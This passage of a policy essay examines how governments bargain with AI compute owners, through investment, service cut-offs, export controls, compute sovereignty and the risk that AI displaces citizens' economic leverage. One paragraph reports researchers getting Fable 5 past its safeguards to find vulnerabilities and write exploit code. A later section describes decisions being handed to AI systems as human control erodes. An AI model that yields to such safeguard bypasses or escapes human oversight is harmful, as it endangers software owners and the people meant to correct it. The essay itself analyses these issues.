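When a company chooses the next county, a town loses the whole project, but the national economy loses very little. The national government has to worry about total investment and about projects that leave the country. Its reliance on the firms therefore depends partly on how much AI spending contributes to growth.

US investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), an AP report on the government's first estimate. The government later raised its estimate of overall growth for the quarter to 4.3 per cent. Business investment contributed a little over 2 percentage points of this, according to Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a market commentary.

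But the United States imports much of the equipment, and GDP counts only domestic production. A billion dollars spent on imported servers adds a billion to investment and subtracts a billion through imports. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler estimated that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth, according to Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*. Even if all business investment had gone into AI, it would have added only about half a point to growth after subtracting those imports. This estimate is rough, partly because some imported equipment was probably still in warehouses and counted as inventories.

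Estimates for 2025 also differ. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to growth that year. 余's *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低* cites Barron's figures in which AI-related items account for 37 per cent of growth in the first nine months. With the economy growing at 2.1 per cent, that would be nearly 0.8 points. The higher figure includes software and research of all kinds, so it probably overstates AI's contribution.

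The economy also depends on AI share prices. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that richer households are spending more because their shares have gained value, while real wages have barely risen. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce consumer spending as well as investment. This gives governments more reason to fear a collapse of the whole boom than the cancellation of one company's projects, which rivals could take over.

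### The threat to build abroad

Three events around the US elections of 3 November 2026, in which many local voters backed restrictions on data centres, offer a first test of whether companies will leave the country. On 4 November Google announced that it would invest $15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028 (Reuters, *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028*). Despite the timing, the election result did not cause the investment, though Google may well have expected opposition at home. Google had been building in Malaysia since 2024, and Infobae's *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos* (2026) reports that it announced a related water project on 2 November, the day before Americans voted. Google could not have arranged the new campuses, reservoir and clean-energy partnership overnight.

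Anthropic also filed its share-offering documents publicly before the vote, on 26 October. In them, the company warned investors about moratoria, opposition to data centres and its reliance on sites in the United States. It was expanding abroad partly to reduce that reliance, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, which draws on Dow Jones. The warning is weak evidence of a threat to leave, because companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The range of dangers described in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* suggests this motive.

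Anthropic's contracts tie it to the United States for now. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists agreements worth about $94 billion for data centres in Texas and New York. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which describes an earlier confidential prospectus, reports that about 80 per cent of the company's planned infrastructure spending is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Most of that money goes to suppliers such as Google and Amazon, which have more freedom than Anthropic to decide where to put the machines.

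On 20 November President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. He gave no rate or details and said he had not yet told his own officials. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) points out that Congress holds the power to tax, and Trump did not name any other authority he might use. His remarks show that the government takes the possibility of relocation seriously and can threaten the companies in return.

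A tax of this kind would help an American town only if the company's best alternative were abroad. Suppose a foreign site were worth 80 to the company and a site in another state 75. A tax of 30 would cut the foreign site's value to 50, but the other state would then be the next-best choice, so the town's share would rise only from 10 to 12.5. Trump described this domestic competition when he said that companies unwelcome in Texas or California would go to West Virginia, according to Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’*. In the same appearance he urged communities to make developers pay them, which is harder to do when another state would take the project.

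Moving abroad has practical limits too. Services that must respond quickly need computers near their users, although companies can train models farther away. The consultant Stanislav Kazanov told Sunnucks, in *Data center diaspora*, that he expected companies to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power before going overseas. Arnold Platz, who runs a technology recycling firm, told Sunnucks that the likely result was "diversification, not an exodus". Foreign sites also need advanced American chips, which the US government can refuse to license for export. Threatening to leave therefore gives a company far more leverage over a town than over the United States.

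### What Malaysia obtained

Malaysia secured several commitments from Google. The company will pay for all the electricity its campuses use and for their connections to the grid, and it plans to add more than a gigawatt of clean energy. It will also pay $160 million for a reservoir and treatment plant in the state of Negeri Sembilan. These will supply 65 million litres of drinking water a day, and the state government will take them over when they are completed. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that his government had imposed conditions and Google had accepted them.

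The waterworks cost only about 1 per cent of the planned investment, and the data centre will use some of the water. Google projects more than 9,000 jobs once the campuses are running and an average contribution to GDP of $1.1 billion a year during construction. Anwar had reason to present the deal as a victory, so it is uncertain how much Google conceded beyond what it would have offered anyway.

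Malaysia could ask for something in return because it had other investors, which gave it a better outside option than a town with a single bidder. Oracle, Amazon, Alibaba and ByteDance are expanding there, and companies have announced more than 6 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to *Google вложит $15 млрд в дата-центры Малайзии* (2026). Malaysia also has relatively cheap land and is close to Singapore.

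Many Latin American governments have less choice. The New Republic argues that pressure from Washington makes Chinese AI companies risky partners for them, leaving American firms as the most practical option. In the Mexican state of Querétaro, residents have linked data centres to blackouts and water restrictions, but operators do not have to publish the figures that would show whether they are right. Brazil has proposed tying tax incentives to clean energy and reserving 10 per cent of each centre's processing capacity for the domestic market. Unlike waterworks or training courses, this would give Brazilians some of the compute itself. A year after the government introduced the programme, it was still under debate.

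A wealthy host can take part in a project as well as provide the site. Abu Dhabi is planning a 5-gigawatt campus, and its own company G42 is working with OpenAI, Oracle and other foreign partners on the first large cluster. G42's involvement may give Abu Dhabi more say than it would have as a landlord, though the campus still depends on American chips.

Malaysia may have its best chance to negotiate better terms when companies want to expand. Its deputy prime minister told parliament in July 2026 that data centres could consume a third of the country's energy by 2035. The government now approves projects only after checking that there is enough electricity and water, according to Fakti.bg's *Google to Invest $15 Billion in Malaysia*. Once a company has several campuses in the country, starting again elsewhere will be costly, and each extension will give the government another chance to bargain,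 as long as the United States continues to allow AI chip exports to Malaysia.

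## Control over who may use compute

The owner of a running data centre decides who may use it, for what purpose and at what price. A government may have no say in these decisions even if the data centre is on its territory. If the government is a customer, the decisions affect its relationship with the firms. They can also affect its relationship with citizens, because a state may rent computers to watch people or to do work it once needed people to do.

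### The means of control

Cloud companies and model developers require every customer to accept terms of use, which may prohibit certain kinds of research or surveillance. A company that thinks a customer has broken its terms can suspend the account. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes this as private governance, because the terms are private contracts but can work like public rules on access to infrastructure. It argues that people's rights are most at risk when they need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace and gives no reasons for its decisions, and nobody can effectively review those decisions.

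A developer can also reserve its strongest model for chosen customers. Anthropic at first gave only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos model because it considered the model too disruptive for wider release. Less than three months later, it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In September, it offered Fable 5.1 to everyone but Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That month, OpenAI also limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

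These restrictions can protect people who will never use the models, because a model that finds software flaws for a hospital's security team can also find them for an attacker. But the restrictions also let the developer choose which hospitals, banks and governments can repair their systems first.

Price and priority matter most when capacity is short. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the number of tokens (small pieces of text) the world's AI chips can process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. If supply and demand started equal, suppliers could meet only 30 to 40 per cent of demand a year later and would have to raise prices or decide whom to serve first. Epoch warns that the two growth rates are hard to compare, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

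Anthropic used both methods when it brought Fable 5 back after a suspension. For the first week, most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after that they had to buy credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Large buyers can avoid some of this by reserving capacity in advance. ICLE, a law-and-economics think tank that opposes strict European sovereignty rules, argues that AI developers and hyperscalers have already tied up the best capacity in multi-year contracts, so smaller European buyers have to accept the market price.

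### How a service becomes a dependence

A customer gradually adapts its data, software, security procedures and staff training to one supplier, which makes switching expensive. Suppose that a ministry gets a value of 100 from its present cloud service and would get 95 from a rival's. If moving were free, the ministry's outside option, meaning what it would get by leaving, would be worth 95. If the ministry and its supplier split the difference evenly, the supplier could claim 2.5. If moving costs 40 in rewritten software and interrupted work, the outside option falls to 55 and the supplier can claim 22.5, even though the rival's service is as good as before.

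In an obsolescing bargain, a company loses bargaining power to the host government once it has invested in the country. Here the company that owns the data centre gains power over its customers as they build their systems around it. A customer therefore has its best chance to insist on a long notice period or a right to take its data away before it signs.

Switching models may not free a customer from a cloud company's control, because competing models can run on the same company's cloud. How much notice a supplier gives can matter as much as the cost of moving, because a customer that could comfortably move in a year may be unable to cope if the service stops without warning.

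A company that cuts off one government gives every other government a reason to prepare an alternative, even if the contract it gives up is small. A firm that sells to many states therefore stands to lose business if it makes repeated threats.

### Four cut-offs

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 differ in who made the decision and how much the user lost.

| User | Who acted, and why | What the user lost | Notice and substitute |
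|---|---|---|---|
| Chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Microsoft or the court (disputed), because of US sanctions | His Microsoft email account | Notice unclear; he moved to Proton Mail |
| An Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft, to prevent mass surveillance | Certain cloud storage and AI services | Microsoft named no substitute |
| Cursor, a coding tool, 2026 | OpenAI, because SpaceX had bought Cursor | Its contract for OpenAI's models, including future ones | 76 days; rival models |
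| Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Anthropic, to comply with a US government order | Both models, for 18 days | No notice; Anthropic's older models or a rival's |

The prosecutor's case concerned email, which needs no AI chips, but it shows how hard it can be to establish who cut off a user. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked Khan's account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both statements can be true, since a company can keep serving an organisation while one of its officials loses his account. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any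 services to ICC* describes such an arrangement.

The remaining disagreement is about who decided to disconnect Khan. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had suspended his account and said it had done so in consultation with the court. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* attributes a different version to Microsoft, in which the court itself moved Khan to Proton, a Swiss service. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later asked the British Parliament to correct its evidence and maintained that the court had made the decisions about user access.

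In every version, the reason was an American order that barred US companies from serving Khan. The US government therefore had the leverage and applied it through Microsoft. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* calls this the chokepoint effect, a term from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman for the ability of whoever controls a network's hub to cut others off from it. If Microsoft's account is right, the court disconnected its own prosecutor, so the company did not have to refuse service.

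Microsoft enforced its own terms of use in the Israeli case. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that an Israeli unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled those services but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

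This refusal may have protected people who had no vote in Israel and no contract with Microsoft. But it depended heavily on journalists, because Microsoft promises not to read its customers' files. The company searched its own financial records and correspondence instead, and Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information it could not access. Smith's message also doesn't show that the surveillance stopped, since the unit could have moved the recordings to another supplier or to its own machines.

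OpenAI's dispute over Cursor was with another company, SpaceX, which had bought the firm behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms because other companies of Elon Musk's had broken them. It proposed to end the service on 12 November, the latest date the contract permitted, and to give Cursor no new models in the meantime.

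OpenAI also sells a competing tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into a competitive weapon. Whatever OpenAI's motive, Cursor did not depend heavily on OpenAI, because programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, and Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, trains models itself. The case clearly meets only the first of the four conditions for harmful dependence, since many programmers rely on such tools. A public agency with no alternative supplier and no such notice clause would be in far more danger.

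### What states can do to firms

The US government prompted the fourth cut-off. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using the models. The order also applied inside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

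The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which also rents compute to Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but also in settling quickly. It trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests.

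Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable future models, staff to work with its evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The Commerce Department dropped the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to these commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while foreign partners had to wait.

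The episode is strong evidence that governments do not simply yield to these firms. The state could withhold legal permission to sell, which Anthropic could not get elsewhere. But under the settlement, officials will examine Anthropic's models partly on compute the company provides and with help from its staff. This dependence gives the company some new leverage over the government.

The US government had clashed with Anthropic earlier in 2026 over the company's terms of use. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of its models. It also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies fill government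 orders first when national defence requires it.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was too risky to use and the other that it was too valuable to do without. Anthropic did not give way. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, the department applied the label, and Anthropic challenged it in court. OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately. In the game from the opening section, Anthropic had a good exit because it had other customers, but the government had little need to keep Anthropic because it could replace the company. Anthropic could therefore hold to its terms but could not make the department accept them.

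Emergency production powers would matter more in a severe shortage of compute, because a government that could move its own orders to the front of the queue would depend less on how compute owners set priorities. It is less clear that such powers could compel a developer to retrain a model or remove a safeguard, because that would change the product as well as the order of delivery.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) presents compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies. Because many developers rent their machines, a government could require a few hyperscalers to keep records of very large users and enforce rules on them, instead of dealing with every developer separately. Concentrated ownership makes people worry about the firms, but it also makes this approach easier and can help a state control them.

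### Control through chips

The United States has used its position in the chip supply chain for longer. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it widened the rules, requiring licences for exports to 43 countries to stop buyers from sending chips on to China, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a much broader system, the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

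The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Nvidia got what it wanted, but the change of president is a simpler explanation than the company's leverage. The replacement rule, which took effect on 19 November, also imposes new restrictions, meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they are not allowed to buy.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This equals the power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It is a tiny fraction of the world total. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, officials will presume that the supplier knew of a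 prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can require US authorisation if the owner starts renting them to different customers. The US government therefore has some control over the use of chips that it does not own and that are outside its territory.

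These powers do not necessarily give American voters more influence. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, but it had not become law by late November, according to IBTimes UK. The administration issued its rule without waiting for the bill. A president can also influence firms personally. The National reports that Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, returned to the post in November after Trump intervened. These cases suggest that a government could command the firms and still become less dependent on its own citizens.

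### Countries that rent from foreign owners

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides a country's control over compute into three questions: how much there is on its territory, which countries the owners come from, and which countries' companies supplied the chips. The study covers nine companies that rent out cloud computing and have about 70 per cent of the world market, so it leaves out machines that governments and companies run only for themselves. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the study's count of countries with AI data centres as 33, while The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives it as 32 and adds that more than 150 countries have virtually no access to the compute needed to train modern models.

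A related census, described in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), divides countries into three groups: the Compute North, which can develop AI; the Compute South, whose machines mainly run finished models; and Compute Deserts, which have no meaningful capacity. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

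People in a country that rents compute from an American firm cannot dismiss the firm's managers or vote for the Congress that regulates it. NZ Herald reports that some officials already feel beholden to foreign companies and governments because they need compute.

American pressure can extend to a country's tax laws. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that tax or regulate American technology firms in ways he considered discriminatory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants digital taxes on U.S. services axed worldwide* reports that at least 18 countries had digital services taxes. The American government was offering to use its leverage on the firms' behalf, against taxes imposed by other countries' elected governments. Such a threat may be only an opening position in trade talks, but even then the country without chips has more to lose if the talks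 fail. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reports that an Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia chips.

### How far local hosting helps

Many governments hope to reduce such risks by having data centres built at home. The buildings are then subject to their own courts, inspectors and tax authorities, and they could seize them in an emergency. But a foreign owner is still within reach of another state, because international law allows states to claim authority over their own companies abroad as well as over what happens on their territory. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

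*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the two claims might conflict. The study collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and recorded the nationality of each operator, meaning the company that runs the centre or provides its cloud services. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects by number but 48 per cent by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value was 56 per cent.

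The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the total value, so the American share in their sample could be anywhere from 48 to about 84 per cent. The sample is also incomplete, especially for China, and the data end in 2024. Even so, it shows that mapping compute by building location can exaggerate how much of it governments outside the United States control. Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends not only on a legal claim but also on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

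Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that keep data in the customer's country or give local staff more authority. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. CIO Dive's summary of the study notes that a country that builds on Nvidia's products would find it costly to switch chipmakers, and that OpenAI's offer may give countries wider access to its models but no more control over the underlying systems.

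A domestic owner would not be subject to American law in the way a US company is, but it would probably still need American chips. The November 2026 rule makes these harder to obtain in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by requiring licences for advanced chips. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report regularly, so a Malaysian company may need a licence to import chips that Google can import without one. This gives these countries an incentive to accept American-owned data centres at a time when they might want their own. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

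The European Union is trying to reserve some computing work for European-owned providers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, its Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of ownership and location requirements, with the strictest for the most sensitive uses. ICLE objects that a general exclusion of foreign providers would mostly hurt European users, who would lose access to the best models and machines.

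The bargaining rule suggests when each side is right. Suppose a foreign service is worth 100 to a country and the best domestic one is worth 60. If the country and the foreign supplier split the gain of 40 evenly, the country gets 80. If the country raises the value of its own service to 80, it gets 90 while still using the foreign one, so the improvement is worth paying for if it costs less than 10. Banning the foreign service after that would leave the country with 80. A ban therefore makes sense only where a sudden cut-off would do so much damage that avoiding the risk is worth giving up 10. That may be true of a tax office or an army, but is unlikely to be true of most businesses.

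Countries that rent compute can also withhold things from the companies that supply it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable local data and access to a large market. It warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives. A large market probably gives a country the most leverage, since a company can replace a source of minerals more easily than hundreds of millions of customers.

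Open-weight models offer some protection too. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run them, and a developer cannot take back a copy that a ministry has installed on its own machines. Many public services could tolerate using models a few months behind the best closed ones. But the ministry would still need replacement chips every few years.

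## When compute replaces the work of citizens

Governments already depend on the owners of compute for investment and computing services. If AI also did the work that people do now, governments would depend less on their citizens. They would have to replace the taxes they collect on wages, largely with revenue from the firms that own the compute.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Both take a great deal of capital to exploit, both tend to end up with a few owners, and both can provide an income that doesn't depend on a productive population. A rentier state, which lives mainly on a resource and not on taxing its people's work, has little financial reason to educate them. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentives. Their argument has four premises:

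1. States and firms invest in people largely because they need them.
2. AI can replace most of what they need people for.
3. The income goes to whoever controls the compute.
4. No other force compels those who receive the income to share it.

If all four hold, schools, wages and welfare all lose their funding, however rich the economy becomes.

The argument starts from the self-interest of governments and employers. A government that taxes wages collects more when its people earn more, so it recovers part of what it spends on schools, roads and courts. Technology companies have offered engineers high pay, free meals and laundry because rivals would otherwise hire them. Some critics object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want them, but the state would no longer get a return on paying teachers.

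Governments already spend a lot of money on people who are unlikely to work again. Pensions, for example, take up a large part of public spending in rich countries. Pensioners do vote, however, which suggests that people can get a share of a country's income without producing any of it. But today's pensioners live among a working majority that expects to retire and wants the system to last. Nobody knows whether the arrangement would survive if hardly anyone worked.

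Drago and Laine accept that governments care about people both for the money they bring in and for their power to remove a government. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nothing else compels sharing. They think democracy is probably necessary for breaking the curse, and they cite Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, as a country that shared its oil income widely.

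*The Intelligence Curse* concedes in a later chapter that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives, but predicts that competition between states will wear that resistance down. One of its examples comes from ancient warfare. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and power spread more widely. AI would concentrate power as bronze did if a state with few people and many machines could defeat or outgrow a state that relied on its population.

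### Taxes, soldiers and gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Their account of taxation is close to Drago and Laine's. As AI produces more of a country's output, taxes on AI profits replace taxes on people's work, and the state has less reason to maintain people's skills.

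The two accounts differ over who ends up in control. Drago and Laine mainly worry about governments and companies that command AI and no longer need anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think competition may push those governments and companies to hand their decisions to AI, because those that insist on human approval will be slower than rivals that don't. Even an owner who wanted to share the income might then have little say over where it went.

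Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a government needs its soldiers and police to obey orders, and that it cannot harm the population they come from too badly, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints and could let a government break up a protest before it grew.

A state may stop needing its citizens' taxes and their military service at different times. A country might automate its offices long before its army. Its citizens would then lose the leverage that comes from paying for the state, but a government that ordered troops to fire on them would still risk a mutiny. In a country that automated its army first, revolt might be hopeless, but nurses and electricians could still halt the economy by striking.

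A government could make up for lost wages by paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for tax revenue. They call the result relative disempowerment if people remain prosperous but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment if machines outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become hard to afford.

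Some of the damage could come before AI can do the work. If companies and students expect a skill to lose its value, they have less reason to invest in it. Fewer people then learn it, which makes the switch to machines more likely.

### Restrepo's model of wages

Wages need not collapse even if people's work hardly matters to the economy. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) sets out a model in which workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI, although their share of output approaches zero. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. His two main assumptions are that AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the total amount of compute keeps growing without limit.

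People and compute can then both do any given kind of work:

X = L + Q / α

Here X is the total amount of the work done, L is the amount people do, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to do one person's work. If α is 2, then 10 units of compute do the work of five people.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Otherwise, its price will rise without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Because the number of people is limited, an economy that left any bottleneck entirely to them would eventually stop growing. In the long run, therefore, machines do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep working alongside them.

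In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills, output Y settles at

Y = A × (Q + C × H).

Q is now all the compute in the economy and H is the number of workers. A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. C is the compute needed to replace one worker in the task hardest for a computer. Before AI, production required both people and machines, so a shortage of either held back output. This equation instead adds the contributions of workers and compute, counting each worker as C units of compute.

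The cap on wages follows from an employer's choice. The employer can hire a worker or rent C units of compute for A × C, so nobody will pay the worker more than that. If workers cost less, employers could hire them, free the compute for other uses and make a profit. They would compete for workers until the wage rose to the cap:

W = A × C.

People who do the supplementary work that companies have left to humans earn less than the cap, because companies would automate the work if it cost more than that. Workers' share of output is C × H / (Q + C × H), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows.

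Suppose that there are 100 workers, that it takes 2 units of compute to replace each of them, and that each unit of compute adds 5 to output:

| Compute | Total output | Wage per worker | All wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,800 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 19,800 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Nobody's pay falls as compute grows, but the threat to stop working becomes much weaker. A strike by all 100 workers would cut output by half in the first row and by 1 per cent in the last. The model also assumes competitive markets, in which workers receive everything they add. If they had to bargain as one group and split the gain evenly, following the rule in the opening section, they would get 500.

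Restrepo also shows that total wages cannot end up below their level before AI. Suppose the 100 workers could produce 800 without AI, or 8 each. If the average wage in the AI economy fell to 6, a company could hire a group of workers, have them work without AI and earn 8 from each. Other companies would do the same, and competition would push the average wage back up to at least 8.

That argument works only if workers don't need any of the resources that the machines use. A farm without AI still uses land and fuel, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo concedes this, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, which is little help to workers who own no land.

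Other economists reach gloomier results. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can collapse even before AI can do everything. This happens if automation moves faster than the economy builds up capital, leaving too many workers for the capital available.

Restrepo's guarantee also applies only to workers as a group, not to each worker. A specialist may earn 40 because no computer can do one essential part of her job. When AI can do that part with 2 units of compute, her wage drops to 10. If chips are scarce, companies automate gradually and pay has time to adjust. If chips are plentiful and software limits automation, each advance can suddenly cut some people's pay, and total wages can drop for a while, though not below their level before AI.

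Restrepo compares computers with human brains, which by common estimates perform between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 match at most about 2 million of the world's 8 billion human brains. If that total tripled every year, as in Epoch AI's simple projection, machines would match all human brains after roughly 8 to 12 years. However, brains are a poor guide to how much computation particular jobs need. AI already writes software with far less than the comparison implies, and it still cannot do many kinds of physical work.

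In the last row of the table, a government that paid every worker a second income of 10 would spend 1 per cent of output. Sharing on that scale would hardly slow a country down, although Drago and Laine fear that a state that shared its AI income would fall behind one that did not. People could count on the payments only if they had some way to insist on them.

### The labour market in 2026

The claim that AI can replace most of what states and firms need from people is a forecast. If it is right, the first effects should appear in pay and employment figures. The US labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, was 53.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in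 Q3 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) had reported an even lower figure in September, 52.8 per cent for the second quarter. The bureau must have revised that figure since, so a change of a few tenths of a point means little.

Most of the decline happened before generative AI. A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the share was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. At least 9 of the 13 points lost since 1960 had therefore gone before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). McGeever's *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low* (2026) cites analysts who think the balance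 turned against workers about 45 years ago, and attributes the shift to weaker bargaining power, new technology and globalisation.

The long decline also conflicts with the claim by Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the American labour share has been remarkably stable, at around 60 per cent for more than a century. They use a series for the whole economy, while the bureau's figures cover businesses outside farming, but the business figures no longer show a stable share.

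Recent productivity gains may not come from AI either. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, believes the gains so far predate it. Hourly pay after inflation was also still rising, by 1.0 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, according to The Tribune. Hours worked grew during the quarter, though only barely.

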